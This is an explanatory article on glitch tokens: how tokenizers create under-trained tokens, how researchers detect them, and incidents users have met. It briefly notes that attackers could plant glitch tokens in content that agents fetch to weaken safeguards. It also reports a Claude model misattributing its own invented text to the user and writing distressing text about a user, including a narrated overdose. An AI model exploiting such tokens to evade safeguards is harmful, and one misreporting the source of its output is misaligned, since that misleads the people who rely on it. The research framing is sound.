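# Glitch tokens in deployed language models: practical safety risk or curiosity?

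## What glitch tokens are and what the dispute is about

A glitch token is an entry in a language model's vocabulary that makes the model misbehave on simple tasks. The best-known one is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username with a space in front. In early 2023, two researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat it, and ChatGPT answered "distribute". Researchers have since found glitch tokens in many other models, but they disagree about how much the tokens matter. Some consider them a reliability and security problem in products people depend on, while others consider them an engineering leftover with little effect on real use.

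The fault occurs in the step where text enters the model, so understanding the dispute requires knowing roughly how that step works.

### From text to tokens to numbers

A language model predicts how a text continues. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list called the vocabulary, so the model works with these numbers rather than with letters. GPT-2 and GPT-3, the OpenAI models in which glitch tokens were first reported, share a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" is number 43,453.

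The model looks up each token's number in a table to find its embedding, a list of learned numbers that represents the token. In the smallest GPT-2, the list is 768 numbers long. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) illustrate the process in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* with the sentence "Jack is a boy, Jane is a". The tokenizer splits the sentence into tokens, the table supplies their embeddings, and the model computes a probability for every possible next token, with "girl" the most likely. An embedding doesn't explicitly record a token's spelling, so the model can learn about a string's letters or meaning only from training. Training starts with random values and adjusts a token's embedding when the token occurs in the training text.

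Most tokenizers today come from byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds tokens by merging pieces that often appear next to each other. Take the four-word text "tan tan tan ban". BPE starts with the letters t, a, n and b as its vocabulary and counts neighbouring pairs inside the words. The pair a + n occurs four times, t + a three times, and b + a once. BPE merges the most common pair, which adds "an" to the vocabulary. The text is now t·an, t·an, t·an, b·an, and the most common pair is t + an, so BPE adds "tan" next. If it stops there, the vocabulary has six entries (t, a, n, b, an, tan), and the tokenizer has two merge rules, which it applies in order to any new text. It turns "tan" into one token, "ban" into two (b, an) and "nab" into three. A real tokenizer usually starts from bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and learns tens of thousands of merges, but the procedure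 is the same.

The rules always split the same text in the same way, but the vocabulary allows other splits. For example, "tan" can also be split as t + an or t + a + n. Different sequences of tokens that spell exactly the same characters are called equivalent tokenizations, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. Models perform better on them than one might expect. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three models trained to follow instructions on 20 benchmarks, with the text randomly split into finer tokens than usual. On average, Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance, Llama-3.1-8B 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B 73.1%.

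A model may handle a name well when the name is split into several tokens but fail when a single token represents it. Li and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 family, about "The Nitrome". The tokenizer split the name into "Nit" and "rome", and the model described the game studio Nitrome. When they deleted the space, "TheNitrome" became a single token, and the model gave an answer about curry.

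### Why some tokens go untrained

Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, attribute glitch tokens to building the tokenizer separately, before training the model. Developers usually build the tokenizer on a smaller body of text, often different from the model's, so a string can be common in the tokenizer's text but missing from the model's. If the makers of the toy tokenizer then trained a model on text without the word "tan", the token would stay in the vocabulary, but no training example would use its embedding. In models with separate input and output tables, the input embedding would stay near its starting value, or drift towards zero if the training method shrinks all weights a little at each step. Land and Bartolo call such tokens "under-trained" and reserve "untrained" for cases with clear signs that the token never occurred in training.

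Glitch tokens also cause problems as output. At every step of training, the model scores each token in the vocabulary as a possible next token, and training lowers the scores of the wrong ones. If a token is never the right answer, its score is only ever lowered. This would account for both parts of the odd behaviour, since the token carries almost no information as input and the model has learned never to write it.

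A token can also be rare or absent in training because BPE keeps every intermediate piece it makes on the way to a longer token. In the toy vocabulary, "an" exists partly as a step towards "tan". If the model's training text has plenty of "tan" and no other word with "an" in it, the second merge rule turns every "an" into part of "tan", and the shorter token never appears. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the real example of " practition". GPT-2's vocabulary also contains " practitioner" and " practitioners", so the fragment hardly ever stands alone. The post counts 13 occurrences of " practition" in OpenWebText, a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, against 9,942 of " practitioner". Most of the 13 were misspellings or words broken across lines.

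Comparing models supports the mismatch explanation. The developers of GPT-NeoX, an open model, used the same dataset, The Pile, to build its tokenizer and train the model. Among roughly a thousand of the most likely candidates, Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in GPT-NeoX and 14 in Pythia 6.7B, a related model. They confirmed 178 in OLMo 7B, which uses the GPT-NeoX tokenizer but was trained on different data, and 200 in GPT-J, which uses GPT-2's tokenizer. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference between Pythia and OLMo, since they are nearly the same size.

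"Under-trained" describes a cause and "glitch" a symptom, and a token can have one without the other. " SolidGoldMagikarp" does not occur in any file of OpenWebText, yet Land and Bartolo's confirmed list for GPT-2 omits it, while their list for GPT-J includes it. Li and colleagues count a token as a glitch token if a model fails to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Language models often miscount letters, so even a well-trained token can meet this definition.

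### The discovery of " SolidGoldMagikarp"

Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins were not looking for any of this. In January 2023 they were at SERI-MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, working on a method for generating prompts that make a model produce a chosen output. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, recount how they sorted token embeddings into clusters and, to see what each cluster was about, looked up the token nearest to its centre. The same handful of strings kept turning up, with no connection to the cluster: " SolidGoldMagikarp", " TheNitromeFan", "cloneembedreportprint". Their first guess, that these tokens had unusually small embeddings, was wrong. The tokens lay close to the centre of the whole cloud of 50,257. (This held for the smallest GPT-2 and for GPT-J. In the largest GPT-2 the odd tokens tended to lie as far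 out as possible, which the two could not explain.)

They googled the strings and found nothing substantial, so they asked ChatGPT about them and then asked it to repeat them. ChatGPT repeated " TheNitromeFan" as "182" and " guiActiveUn" as "reception". For most of the strings, its reply stalled.

Rumbelow and Watkins then tested davinci-instruct-beta, an early instruction-following version of GPT-3, at temperature 0, which should make the output the same every time. They asked it to repeat each string, using twelve different wordings. The replies included evasions ("I can't hear you"), unrelated words, long spellings of something else and a few insults, such as "You're a jerk" in response to "StreamerBot". But for " guiActiveUn" the model wrote "You are a banana" and "You are not a robot" about equally often. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the most likely continuations had nearly equal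 probabilities, so tiny rounding errors determined which one the model produced.

They then ran the entire vocabulary through the repetition test. After a second pass with ChatGPT, 374 tokens remained. They sorted these by judgement into 133 "truly weird" tokens and 241 "merely confused" ones, with no sharp line between the groups. The confused ones were mostly word fragments such as "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website".

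Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, tested whether strange strings are just hard to copy, using three models that anyone can download. They showed each model three examples of correct copying and then a new string.

| Model | Correct on 85 anomalous tokens | Correct on 100 English words | Correct on 100 nonsense strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 18 | 82 | 89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 43 | 98 | 94 |
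| GPT-J | 17 | 100 | 100 |

Random strings of letters and digits caused few problems, because the tokenizer splits them into several familiar tokens. GPT-J copied all of these strings but only a fifth of the anomalous tokens.

In the comments under the original post, readers traced several of the strings to r/counting, a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp, TheNitromeFan, Adinida and Smartstocks were all on its leaderboard. Willison's *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"* links another glitch token to davidjl123, the forum's top counter, with 163,477 posts. Probably these names appeared often enough in the tokenizer's text to get their own tokens, and the comments, which contained little besides a number, then dropped out of the model's training text. One commenter thought the model returned numbers for " TheNitromeFan"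 and similar tokens because numbers had surrounded them in whatever training text remained.

Text that names the Reddit user may still not train the model on the token " SolidGoldMagikarp", which begins with a space. Reddit usually writes the name as "u/SolidGoldMagikarp", with no space before it. According to *A New Class of Glitch Tokens*, the GPT-2 tokenizer splits this into "u", "/", "Solid" and "GoldMagikarp", so the token with the leading space does not appear.

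In a third post, *SolidGoldMagikarp III* (2023), Rumbelow and Watkins went through the remaining tokens. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" came from the back end of an online shop, apparently from the page for an ivory or champagne-coloured dress. Ten tokens came from the game Kerbal Space Program and several more from Minecraft logs. Another group came from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game, including three tokens that a reader traced to a short-lived in-game dungeon sponsored by an ice-cream chain. In *Glitch Token Catalog*, a LessWrong user searched OpenWebText for the tokens still unidentified and found a source for all but "?????-" and "?????-?????-".

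Other people besides Rumbelow and Watkins noticed the token. A Twitter thread of 2 February 2023, *What are some of your favourite language model tokens?*, already mentions it as a curiosity. One participant was using it to tell models apart, since ChatGPT answered "distribute" and the older text-davinci-002 answered "disperse". By 14 February ChatGPT no longer misbehaved on these strings, and Rumbelow and Watkins concluded that OpenAI had patched it. The GPT-3 models in OpenAI's test interface still misbehaved.

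### Three questions in one dispute

Whether this was a warning or a funny story depends on which risk one means, and people debating it tend to conflate three different risks.

Whether ordinary users meet glitch tokens by accident depends on how often the strings occur in real text and on whether the token is reachable, meaning that the tokenizer produces it from some ordinary text. The risk also depends on how easily users can recognize the failure. An off-topic reply about curry is easy to dismiss, but *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a less obvious case. The model tested correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but it described "fortawesome", a single glitch token, as a fort-building game. A user who did not already know the answer could easily believe the second description.

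One question is whether glitch tokens help an attacker. Their rarity is no protection, because an attacker chooses the string. A token helps only if it achieves something that plain rewording or a well-known trick would not. The answer also depends on access. Someone who can only send text to a model is limited to reachable tokens, which are those the tokenizer can produce from text, while someone who can pass token numbers directly or alter the tokenizer's files has more options.

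One question is whether errors spread through software built on a model. Many programs now use a model to fill in a database field, complete a function name or look up a record. They need the exact string back, and often no person reads the output before the next step uses it. Tang and colleagues argue that one wrong string can then make the whole workflow fail. A glitch token that is extremely rare across all users could still break one company's system every day if it is the name of that company's product.

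Evidence about deliberate attacks with glitch tokens is of little use for judging how often people type them by accident, and vice versa. A test that inserts glitch tokens into harmful requests measures what an attacker might get, but not how often anyone types them innocently. Even if a search of chat logs finds almost none, an attacker might still be able to exploit one.

### The case for concern and the case for indifference

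People who consider glitch tokens a safety risk worry mainly because a prompt containing one can look entirely normal. A single space can determine whether the model answers correctly. The strings are often names and code identifiers, which people paste without thinking and software processes by the million. The problem did not end with GPT-3, as Tang and colleagues cite user reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.

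Land and Bartolo add that models increasingly act as agents, which fetch web pages, files and database entries on their own. A glitch token can then arrive in text that no user typed, and anyone who can edit that text can plant one. They also warn that such a token pushes a model outside the range of inputs it trained on, which could make its safeguards easier to get around. These points reflect the practice in computer security of studying ways to break a system before anyone has come to harm. A reader of the original post praised it as a sign of this "security mindset" and wanted far more people to be finding out how models break.

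The case for treating glitch tokens as a curiosity starts with their cause, which is well understood. They arise at a specific stage of development, and developers can avoid most of them by building the tokenizer on the text they train the model on, as GPT-NeoX's developers did. OpenAI appears to have dealt with the original strings in ChatGPT within weeks, and a later review in the post's comments describes the phenomenon as mostly or entirely gone from the models of its day. More training data also helps, because a larger dataset contains enough misspellings, line breaks and odd variants to give even a rare token some training. *Glitch Token Catalog* predicts that tokens like " practition" will stop misbehaving for this reason.

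The sceptics also doubt that the examples have much to do with real use, since hardly anybody types "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" into a chatbot. One commenter, considering how to keep a product from giving offence, would rather start with prompts that users might realistically write than with "crazy edge cases like 'StreamerBot'". Another did not "understand the fuss" and suspected a known statistical effect called hubness, in which a few points in high-dimensional data are near neighbours of a great many others. The effect had appeared in music retrieval systems years before. The sceptics also argue that attackers have simpler methods that work on any model and don't require searching a vocabulary for broken entries. On this view, the remaining failures would add little to the wrong answers that language models give for other reasons.

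## How many glitch tokens vocabulary scans find

Published counts of glitch tokens range from well under 1% of a model's vocabulary to almost 20%, so sceptics and worried researchers can each cite figures that support their view. Most of the variation comes from how researchers test tokens, and much less from differences between models.

### Finding candidates in the embedding tables

Land and Bartolo developed the original method for detecting glitch tokens automatically, which later studies use as a benchmark. It requires access to the model's weights. They set aside tokens they cannot test, rank the rest by signs of poor training in the embeddings, and then prompt the model with the most suspicious ones.

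Land and Bartolo sort the vocabulary by converting each token to text and running that text through the tokenizer again. If the original token doesn't come back, they class it as unreachable. Cohere's model Command R has over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens. Other tokens don't convert to text at all because they contain only part of a character. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses up to four bytes for one character, and BPE can merge some of those bytes into a token without the rest. Land and Bartolo leave both groups out of the later steps because they can't easily build test prompts from them. They list special tokens separately because developers often reserve some for future use and never train them. AI21's model Jamba has 1,542 untrained special tokens.

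The ranking depends on the model's design. If the model has separate tables for input and output, Land and Bartolo measure the length of each token's input embedding. For an embedding $e$ made up of the numbers $e_1, \dots, e_d$, this is

$$\lVert e \rVert = \sqrt{e_1^2 + \dots + e_d^2}$$

so the embedding (3, 4) has length 5. Tokens that never occur in the training text tend to have very short input embeddings, especially if the developers use weight decay, the slight shrinking of all weights at each training step.

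Some models use a single table for input and output. For these, Land and Bartolo look at the direction of the embedding. Training pushes the embeddings of all tokens that are never the right answer in the same direction. Land and Bartolo take a set $R$ of tokens they know to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and average their embeddings:

$$u = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} E_i$$

They then calculate how far each token's embedding $E_i$ points away from this average, using the cosine distance:

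$$d_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i \rVert \, \lVert u \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. If $u$ is (3, 4), a token at (6, 8) has distance 0 and looks untrained, while a token at (4, −3) has distance 1. Land and Bartolo also tried removing the part all embeddings share before measuring, but this made no consistent difference.

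### Confirming candidates with prompts

Land and Bartolo test the most suspicious 2% of the vocabulary with three prompts, because an odd embedding doesn't prove that a token misbehaves. The prompts make it as easy as possible for the model to repeat the token. One describes a device that repeats its input exactly, gives nineteen examples with the token, and then presents the token once more. Another asks what the token means, after an example in which the answer begins by quoting the word. The third repeats the token many times without a break. They confirm a token as under-trained only if the model gives it a probability below 1% at each of the first three tokens of its reply to every prompt.

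The researchers ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens of OLMo 7B to check how many failures the 2% cut-off misses. The model failed on 191 tokens, of which 175 were among the 993 with the shortest input embeddings, so the cut-off missed about 8% of the failures. OLMo's developers supplied counts of how often each token occurs in the training data, and the embedding measures tracked these counts closely, from tokens that never occur to the most common ones.

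Land and Bartolo applied the method to two dozen models, including these:

| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed / tested | Share of tested | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamba v0.1 | 65,536 | 6 / 1,280 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Command R+ | 255,029 | 75 / 5,012 | 1.5% | 0.03% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 20 / 639 | 3.1% | 0.06% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 / 999 | 6.7% | 0.13% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32,000 | 53 / 637 | 8.3% | 0.17% |
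| StarCoder2 15B | 49,152 | 128 / 968 | 13.2% | 0.26% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 800 / 5,117 | 15.6% | 0.31% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 / 2,540 | 21.9% | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 / 5,117 | 61.8% | 1.23% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,450 / 2,966 | 82.6% | 1.62% |

They report that glitch tokens typically make up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. The two Gemma models use the same tokenizer, yet the smaller one has about four times as many confirmed glitch tokens, so the count depends on the model as well as the tokenizer. The figures for Gemma 2B and Qwen1.5 are probably too low, because most of the tokens tested in those models failed and many more failures are likely beyond the 2% cut-off.

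The confirmed tokens include many strings that nobody would type. Land and Bartolo could trace some tokens in StarCoder2, a code-writing model, to a single file because the data used to train its tokenizer is public. Several long ones came from a document that repeats filler text to show how long a Java variable name can be. Others, for Swiss German words, came from a list of solutions to a Wordle game. *From Where Words Come* (2026) applied Land and Bartolo's software to a smaller StarCoder2 model and found that variable names and their parts made up 44% of the under-trained tokens. In two code models with larger vocabularies, CodeGemma and Qwen 2.5 Coder, most under-trained tokens were words or characters from non-Latin scripts.

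Other confirmed tokens could easily turn up by accident. In the Mistral models, the main group is punctuation followed by a carriage return, an invisible character that Windows files have at the end of each line. A programmer who pastes code from such a file may enter one of these tokens without seeing anything unusual. Land and Bartolo suspect a similar mismatch in how text was cleaned for GPT-2, where even the tab character appears untrained. They recommend that developers clean text the same way when building the tokenizer, training the model and running it.

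Land and Bartolo note that the strict test also misses some tokens that cause errors elsewhere, because a model prompted with nineteen examples can copy strings it would otherwise get wrong. Their counts are best read as the number of tokens a model can hardly write under any circumstances.

### Where embedding length misleads

Whether a short embedding indicates an untrained token depends on how developers trained the model. The code behind GPT-NeoX and Pythia applies weight decay only to weights in use, so the embeddings of untrained tokens stay well above zero in length, though still shorter than most. The first version of OLMo used no weight decay, and Land and Bartolo had to rely on its output table.

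A larger exception is gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. Its input table has the usual group of very short embeddings, but many odd tokens have very long ones. Among tokens not made of basic Latin characters, those with the longest embeddings include fragments of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus, and phrases from Chinese gambling and adult websites. Their embeddings have lengths around 200, while the longest for English tokens, such as " accordingly" and " code", are around 245. A scan for short embeddings would miss these odd tokens. It isn't clear why their embeddings are so long. Some of the tokens must have occurred in training, since OpenAI's models can translate them, but the models fail on others with equally long embeddings.

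Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, looked at the output table of gpt-oss-120B, the larger of the two. The method breaks the table down into perpendicular directions, each with a strength $S_k$, and gives each token $v$ the score

$$\mathrm{WPS}(v) = \sum_k S_k \, |U_{vk}|$$

where $U_{vk}$ is the token's share in direction $k$. The length of the token's embedding is the square root of the sum of the squares of the same terms, so the score is essentially another measure of length. The lowest scores belonged to reserved entries that stand for no text, and just above them was a dense group of Chinese lottery and gambling phrases. Phrases of this type can therefore have long embeddings in the input table and short ones in the output table.

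Miyashita counts every token that scores more than two standard deviations below the average as a candidate. This gives 9,819 candidates in gpt-oss-120B, or 4.88% of its vocabulary, but Miyashita did not test how the model handles them and notes that some may just be rare words. The cut-off would flag tokens even in a model with no glitch tokens, because about 2.3% of values in any bell-shaped distribution fall that far below the average. The share flagged in Gemma-2-2B was 2.17%.

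### Searching for tokens that confuse the model

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, argue that rules based on embeddings may not carry over from one model to another. They look instead for tokens that leave a model unsure what to write. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$ and supply the beginning of the reply, up to the point where the token should appear. They then calculate the entropy of the model's prediction:

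$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} p(v \mid h(t)) \log p(v \mid h(t))$$

Here $h(t)$ is the prompt containing $t$, and $p(v \mid h(t))$ is the probability the model gives to $v as the next token. The entropy is 0 if the model puts all its probability on one token, and log 4, or about 1.39, if it divides the probability equally among four. The aim is to find the batch of untested tokens with the highest total entropy.

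Calculating the entropy exactly takes a separate run of the model for each token, which would save nothing over testing every token directly. Wu and colleagues therefore start from one token $c$ and estimate the entropy of the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings:

$$\hat{H}(t) = H(c) + \nabla H(c) \cdot (e_t - e_c)$$

The gradient $\nabla H(c)$ gives the direction in which entropy rises fastest, and $e_t - e_c$ is the step from embedding $e_c$ to embedding $e_t$. The estimate is good only over short distances, so the search applies it only to neighbours. It tests the eight tokens with the highest estimates, moves to the one with the highest actual entropy, and repeats.

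A token counts as a glitch token if the model's most likely next token is wrong in all three repetition prompts. This definition is looser than Land and Bartolo's. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 20% and a wrong one 30%, it fails the prompt, but Land and Bartolo would not confirm the token as a glitch token.

Across ten models, the first 2,000 tokens that the search picked included 980 glitch tokens on average, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking. The difference was largest for the chat version of Llama 2 7B, with 532 against 186. Land and Bartolo's ranking did slightly better on Qwen2.5-7B. The comparison stops at 2,000 tokens, so these numbers measure how quickly each method finds glitch tokens, not how many exist. The search is also likely to reach some glitch tokens late, because a model's entropy will be low if it always makes the same mistake, such as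 reading "bsite" as "website".

Wu and colleagues exclude special tokens, unreachable tokens and tokens that don't convert to text, arguing that they pose "no real-world risk". This is reasonable for unreachable tokens as long as people can only send text. It is less convincing for tokens that are parts of characters, because a tokenizer may have to build a rare character from them.

### Testing every token on three tasks

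The high counts come from the broader definition of Li and colleagues, which covers any failure to repeat a token, spell it or give its length. They tested seven models, including GPT-4 and two Llama 2 models, and found 7,895 glitch tokens among the 182,517 entries in the models' three vocabularies. They sorted the wrong answers into five types: misspellings, statements that the model could not do the task, unrelated completions, repetitions of the question, and random characters. Some of these failures have little to do with how often a token appears in the training data, such as GPT-4's refusal to repeat a slur.

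Tang and colleagues ran the same three tasks on every vocabulary entry of ten models, most of them more recent. Depending on the model, between 11.86% and 19.50% of the tokens failed at least one task. They also counted glitch tokens under narrower definitions. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any of the three | Share of vocabulary failing any |
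|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11,733 | 16,579 | 22,026 | 17.17% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10,049 | 13,488 | 15,878 | 12.38% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 23,464 | 35,152 | 48,287 | 18.42% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21,740 | 29,560 | 36,045 | 13.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16,884 | 23,706 | 29,451 | 11.86% |
| Mistral-7B | 3,058 | 4,400 | 6,240 | 19.50% |

When only failures at repetition count, the number of glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B falls by almost half. Across all ten models, glitch tokens' share of the vocabulary drops to between 6.8% and 9.6%.

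Failing to count a word's letters is a milder fault than failing to repeat the word, since a model can use a word correctly without knowing how many letters it has. Someone who asks for a summary of a document won't notice that the model can't count letters, but a model that can't repeat a word may put the wrong name in the summary.

Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the length task, so the failures depend on the token, not only on a general weakness at counting. But some strings are harder to count than others, and a weak counter would fail on those first. Comparing models of different sizes is a better check. Llama-3.1-8B and 70B share a tokenizer, and the larger model fails to repeat 14% fewer tokens but fails only the length task on 56% fewer. Between the two Gemma models, the corresponding drops are 7% and 51%. Most of the length failures therefore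 seem to reflect how capable the model is, while the repetition failures depend more on the token.

### Why the counts still differ

The studies' counts still differ when spelling and length are left out. For Llama 3 8B, Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. For Llama 3.1 8B, Wu and colleagues found 1,164 before they stopped at 2,000 candidates, and Tang and colleagues found 11,733 by repetition alone, or 9.1%. The 2% cut-off explains only part of the gap, because when Land and Bartolo tested every eligible OLMo token, only 0.4% failed.

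The strictness of the test probably matters more. Land and Bartolo show the model many examples and accept any probability of at least 1%, while Tang and colleagues ask the model to repeat the string and require a byte-for-byte match. Models often drop a space at the start of a string, even with ordinary tokens. Land and Bartolo vary their prompts to allow for this, but some failures in Tang and colleagues' test may be only missing spaces.

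Tang and colleagues also include tokens that hold only part of a character and can't be converted to text, which the other two studies leave out. The model has to spell these tokens byte by byte and count the bytes. Few users would ask for this, and a failure reveals little about how the model handles the complete character.

### Tokens that rarely appear in text

A vocabulary count weights every token equally, however rarely it occurs. For example, Tang and colleagues found that "rastructure" is a glitch token in Qwen3.8-27B. Like " practition" in GPT-2, it is a fragment that the tokenizer usually merges into a longer token, in this case "Infrastructure", so it hardly ever appears when ordinary text is tokenized. The model handles the longer token correctly.

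Land and Bartolo's check for unreachable tokens would not remove "rastructure", because the tokenizer produces that token when someone enters the string alone. The check only tests whether some string produces a token, not whether people write that string. Miyashita cites LiteToken, a study that reports that about 10% of the tokens in major tokenizers are leftovers of this kind, common while the tokenizer was being built but rare in its final output. Many of the tokens in the ten-model scan could be such leftovers, but the two figures alone don't show how many.

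Measurements by Li and colleagues seem to contradict the idea that glitch tokens are rare in text. In three collections of instructions and chatbot conversations, glitch tokens made up between 2.1% and 3.4% of the text, averaged over the seven models. The share for individual models ranged from 0.9% to 6.7%.

However, at 2–3%, a prompt of 100 tokens would contain two or three glitch tokens on average. If each caused a visible failure, chatbots would go wrong in almost every conversation. The examples suggest that they don't because some glitch tokens are common ones that the model has seen often and probably uses well. Vicuna-13B, a model based on Llama, misspelled "doesn", the first part of "doesn't", and Llama 2 7B gave the length of "Bitmap" as 7 instead of 6. Common tokens like these can push up the share considerably. The 2–3% therefore measures how often text contains something a model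 can't spell, count or repeat on request, and the rate of harmful errors must be far lower.

To estimate the risk of accidental failures, a scan would have to weight each token by how often people use it and how badly the model then goes wrong. None of these scans does both. The total matters even less for deliberate attacks, because an attacker needs only one string that works, and Land and Bartolo found under-trained tokens in every model they tested. Counts are more useful to developers. When the same test is applied to two models, a much higher count in one can indicate a tokenizer that doesn't fit its training data, as it did for OLMo and GPT-NeoX. Developers can also use the count to roughly estimate how much of the vocabulary is wasted on strings the model never learned.

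## What users of deployed products have met

Anyone who can type into a chatbot can trigger a glitch token, and people have done so in products from OpenAI and DeepSeek, though nearly all of them were looking for one. When users doing ordinary work have complained about gibberish, stray characters or endless loops, the cause was something else or is still unknown.

### Glitch tokens that need no special access

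In September 2025, GPT-5 failed to repeat a word. The prompt was "Repeat after me:" followed by "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population". The model replied "ആളുകൾ", which apparently means "people" in Malayalam, a language of southern India. The reply has nearly the right meaning but is in the wrong language and script, so GPT-5 had probably learned roughly what the token means without learning how to write it.

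Finding that word took some expertise, but triggering the fault did not. GPT-5 and GPT-4o share a tokenizer of about 200,000 tokens, which OpenAI has published, so anyone can search the list for suspicious entries and paste them into ChatGPT. When GPT-4o tried to spell "CHKERRQ", a function name from C code, it sometimes came close and sometimes produced something else. The smaller GPT-4o mini could not write the name at all, and when a user asked for a poem containing it, the poem dwelt on the word "terminate". About a hundred other tokens are phrases from Chinese lottery spam. When asked for every second character of one of these phrases, GPT-4o mini reliably produced gibberish.

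DeepSeek's models had similar faults. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1*, a post on LessWrong, describes the token " Nameeee", which begins with a space. When asked "Who is John Nameeee?", the model wrote about John McCain, John the Baptist or "John MP3", among others. It treated "What's Nameeee plus Nameeee?" as "one plus one" or "¼ plus ¼". Users could include the token in an ordinary chat message by typing it mid-sentence, after a space. DeepSeek's chat page did not let them send it alone because of the leading space, so testing it that way required the API, the interface through which programs call a model. The reasoning model r1 sometimes treated " Nameeee" as the marker that ends its reasoning, and its answer then became confused.

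An older post, *SmartyHeaderCode*, covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models between the original GPT-3 cases and GPT-4o. They usually passed repetition and spelling tests, even on tokens near the end of the vocabulary, where BPE puts the rarer strings. A few tokens, however, were "unspeakable". OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and again with GPT-4o. Each change removed most of the known glitch tokens but introduced new ones, so the disappearance of " SolidGoldMagikarp" from ChatGPT did not mean the problem had gone away.

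### How to tell whether a token is to blame

A strange reply can have causes other than a glitch token. The model may never have learned the name in question, the chat software may have changed the text on the way, or the computation may have gone wrong. A tester can distinguish these possibilities in two steps.

The tester first runs the exact prompt through the model's tokenizer, because a space, capital letter or full stop next to the suspect string can change how it is split. The tester checks that the string becomes a single token and notes the token's number. The tester then gives the model the same characters as a different sequence of tokens, changing nothing else. If the fault goes away every time, the original token caused it.

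The "fortawesome" case shows why the second step matters. The model recognized the icon library when the name contained a space, but this is only suggestive, because the space changes the text as well as the tokens, and a model could reasonably treat two spellings as two names. Tang and colleagues also kept the text unchanged and replaced the one glitch token with ordinary tokens that spell the same eleven letters. The model again gave the relevant answer, so only the single token had kept it from using information it already had about the library.

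If the fault remains after one alternative split, the original token may still be the cause, because the new tokens may work no better. In three models, Tang and colleagues replaced each glitch token with its single characters or bytes, and only 48% to 54% of the tokens then passed all their tests. A tester should therefore try several splits before ruling a token out. About 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B can't be checked this way, because they are so short, or so close to single bytes, that no sequence of working tokens spells the same thing. Running a few ordinary words through the same procedure also helps, since unusual splits make a model somewhat less accurate even when nothing is wrong with the original token.

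Users of a commercial chatbot can't normally do the second step, because the product accepts text, not token numbers. They have to rely on weaker comparisons. For GPT-5, they can test gpt-oss, which has essentially the same vocabulary and accepts token numbers. They can also try the same text on a model with a different tokenizer. Claude 4 correctly translated Chinese spam phrases on which GPT-5 often failed. This is consistent with the tokens being at fault but doesn't prove it, because the two models also had different training data.

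### An unfinished prompt in Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues cite user reports about recent models, and the one on GPT-5 is good evidence. The one on Claude Opus 5 is a LessWrong post by Hruss, *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), about a prompt that probably has nothing to do with glitch tokens.

The prompt was "see the below" followed by a dash and nothing else. Claude often responded with what looked like a message from another person instead of asking for the missing text. Hruss at first suspected that other users' prompts were leaking, but later concluded that Claude was continuing an unfinished prompt. A base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant, continues any text it receives. When Hruss asked Claude why it had written the text, Claude consistently attributed it to the user. Small additions to the prompt changed what Claude wrote. "See the math proof below" produced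 a proof, though not a good one, and "see the story below" produced a story.

*What Claude Saw Below* (Nicholls, 2026) traces the first posts about the prompt to 27 July 2026. The prompt worked mainly on Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. By 2 August it no longer worked reliably on Opus 5, possibly because Anthropic had patched it, but the company had not commented publicly. Results had varied considerably even before then. One commenter on Hruss's post got the effect in about 70% of attempts, while another failed more than thirty times on Claude's website and then succeeded through the API.

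Nobody in these discussions tested Claude with the same characters split into different tokens, but people tried variations that come close to that test. According to an analysis that Nicholls cites, the prompt worked reliably with either three hyphens or two hash signs at the end. A glitch token in one ending would not explain why the other worked. Both marks are common in Markdown, a plain-text notation that uses them for dividing lines and headings, so Opus 5 must have seen them very often in training. The wording before them could also vary, but the successful prompts all refer to text that isn't there.

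The incident was still unpleasant for at least one user, more so than what most reports about real glitch tokens describe. Nicholls, a psychologist who studies how chatbots reinforce delusions, had Claude's memory feature switched on, which gave the model a summary of earlier conversations. It wrote an accurate biography of Nicholls's late father. In several hundred further replies, it often portrayed Nicholls as manic or delusional, and one reply narrated a deliberate overdose in Nicholls's voice. Nicholls considers a leak of other users' data very unlikely, since the replies contained phrases Claude often uses and details from Nicholls's own life, but thinks that such text could harm an unprepared reader. The incident is a safety problem, but repairing glitch tokens would not have prevented it.

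### Gibberish and loops

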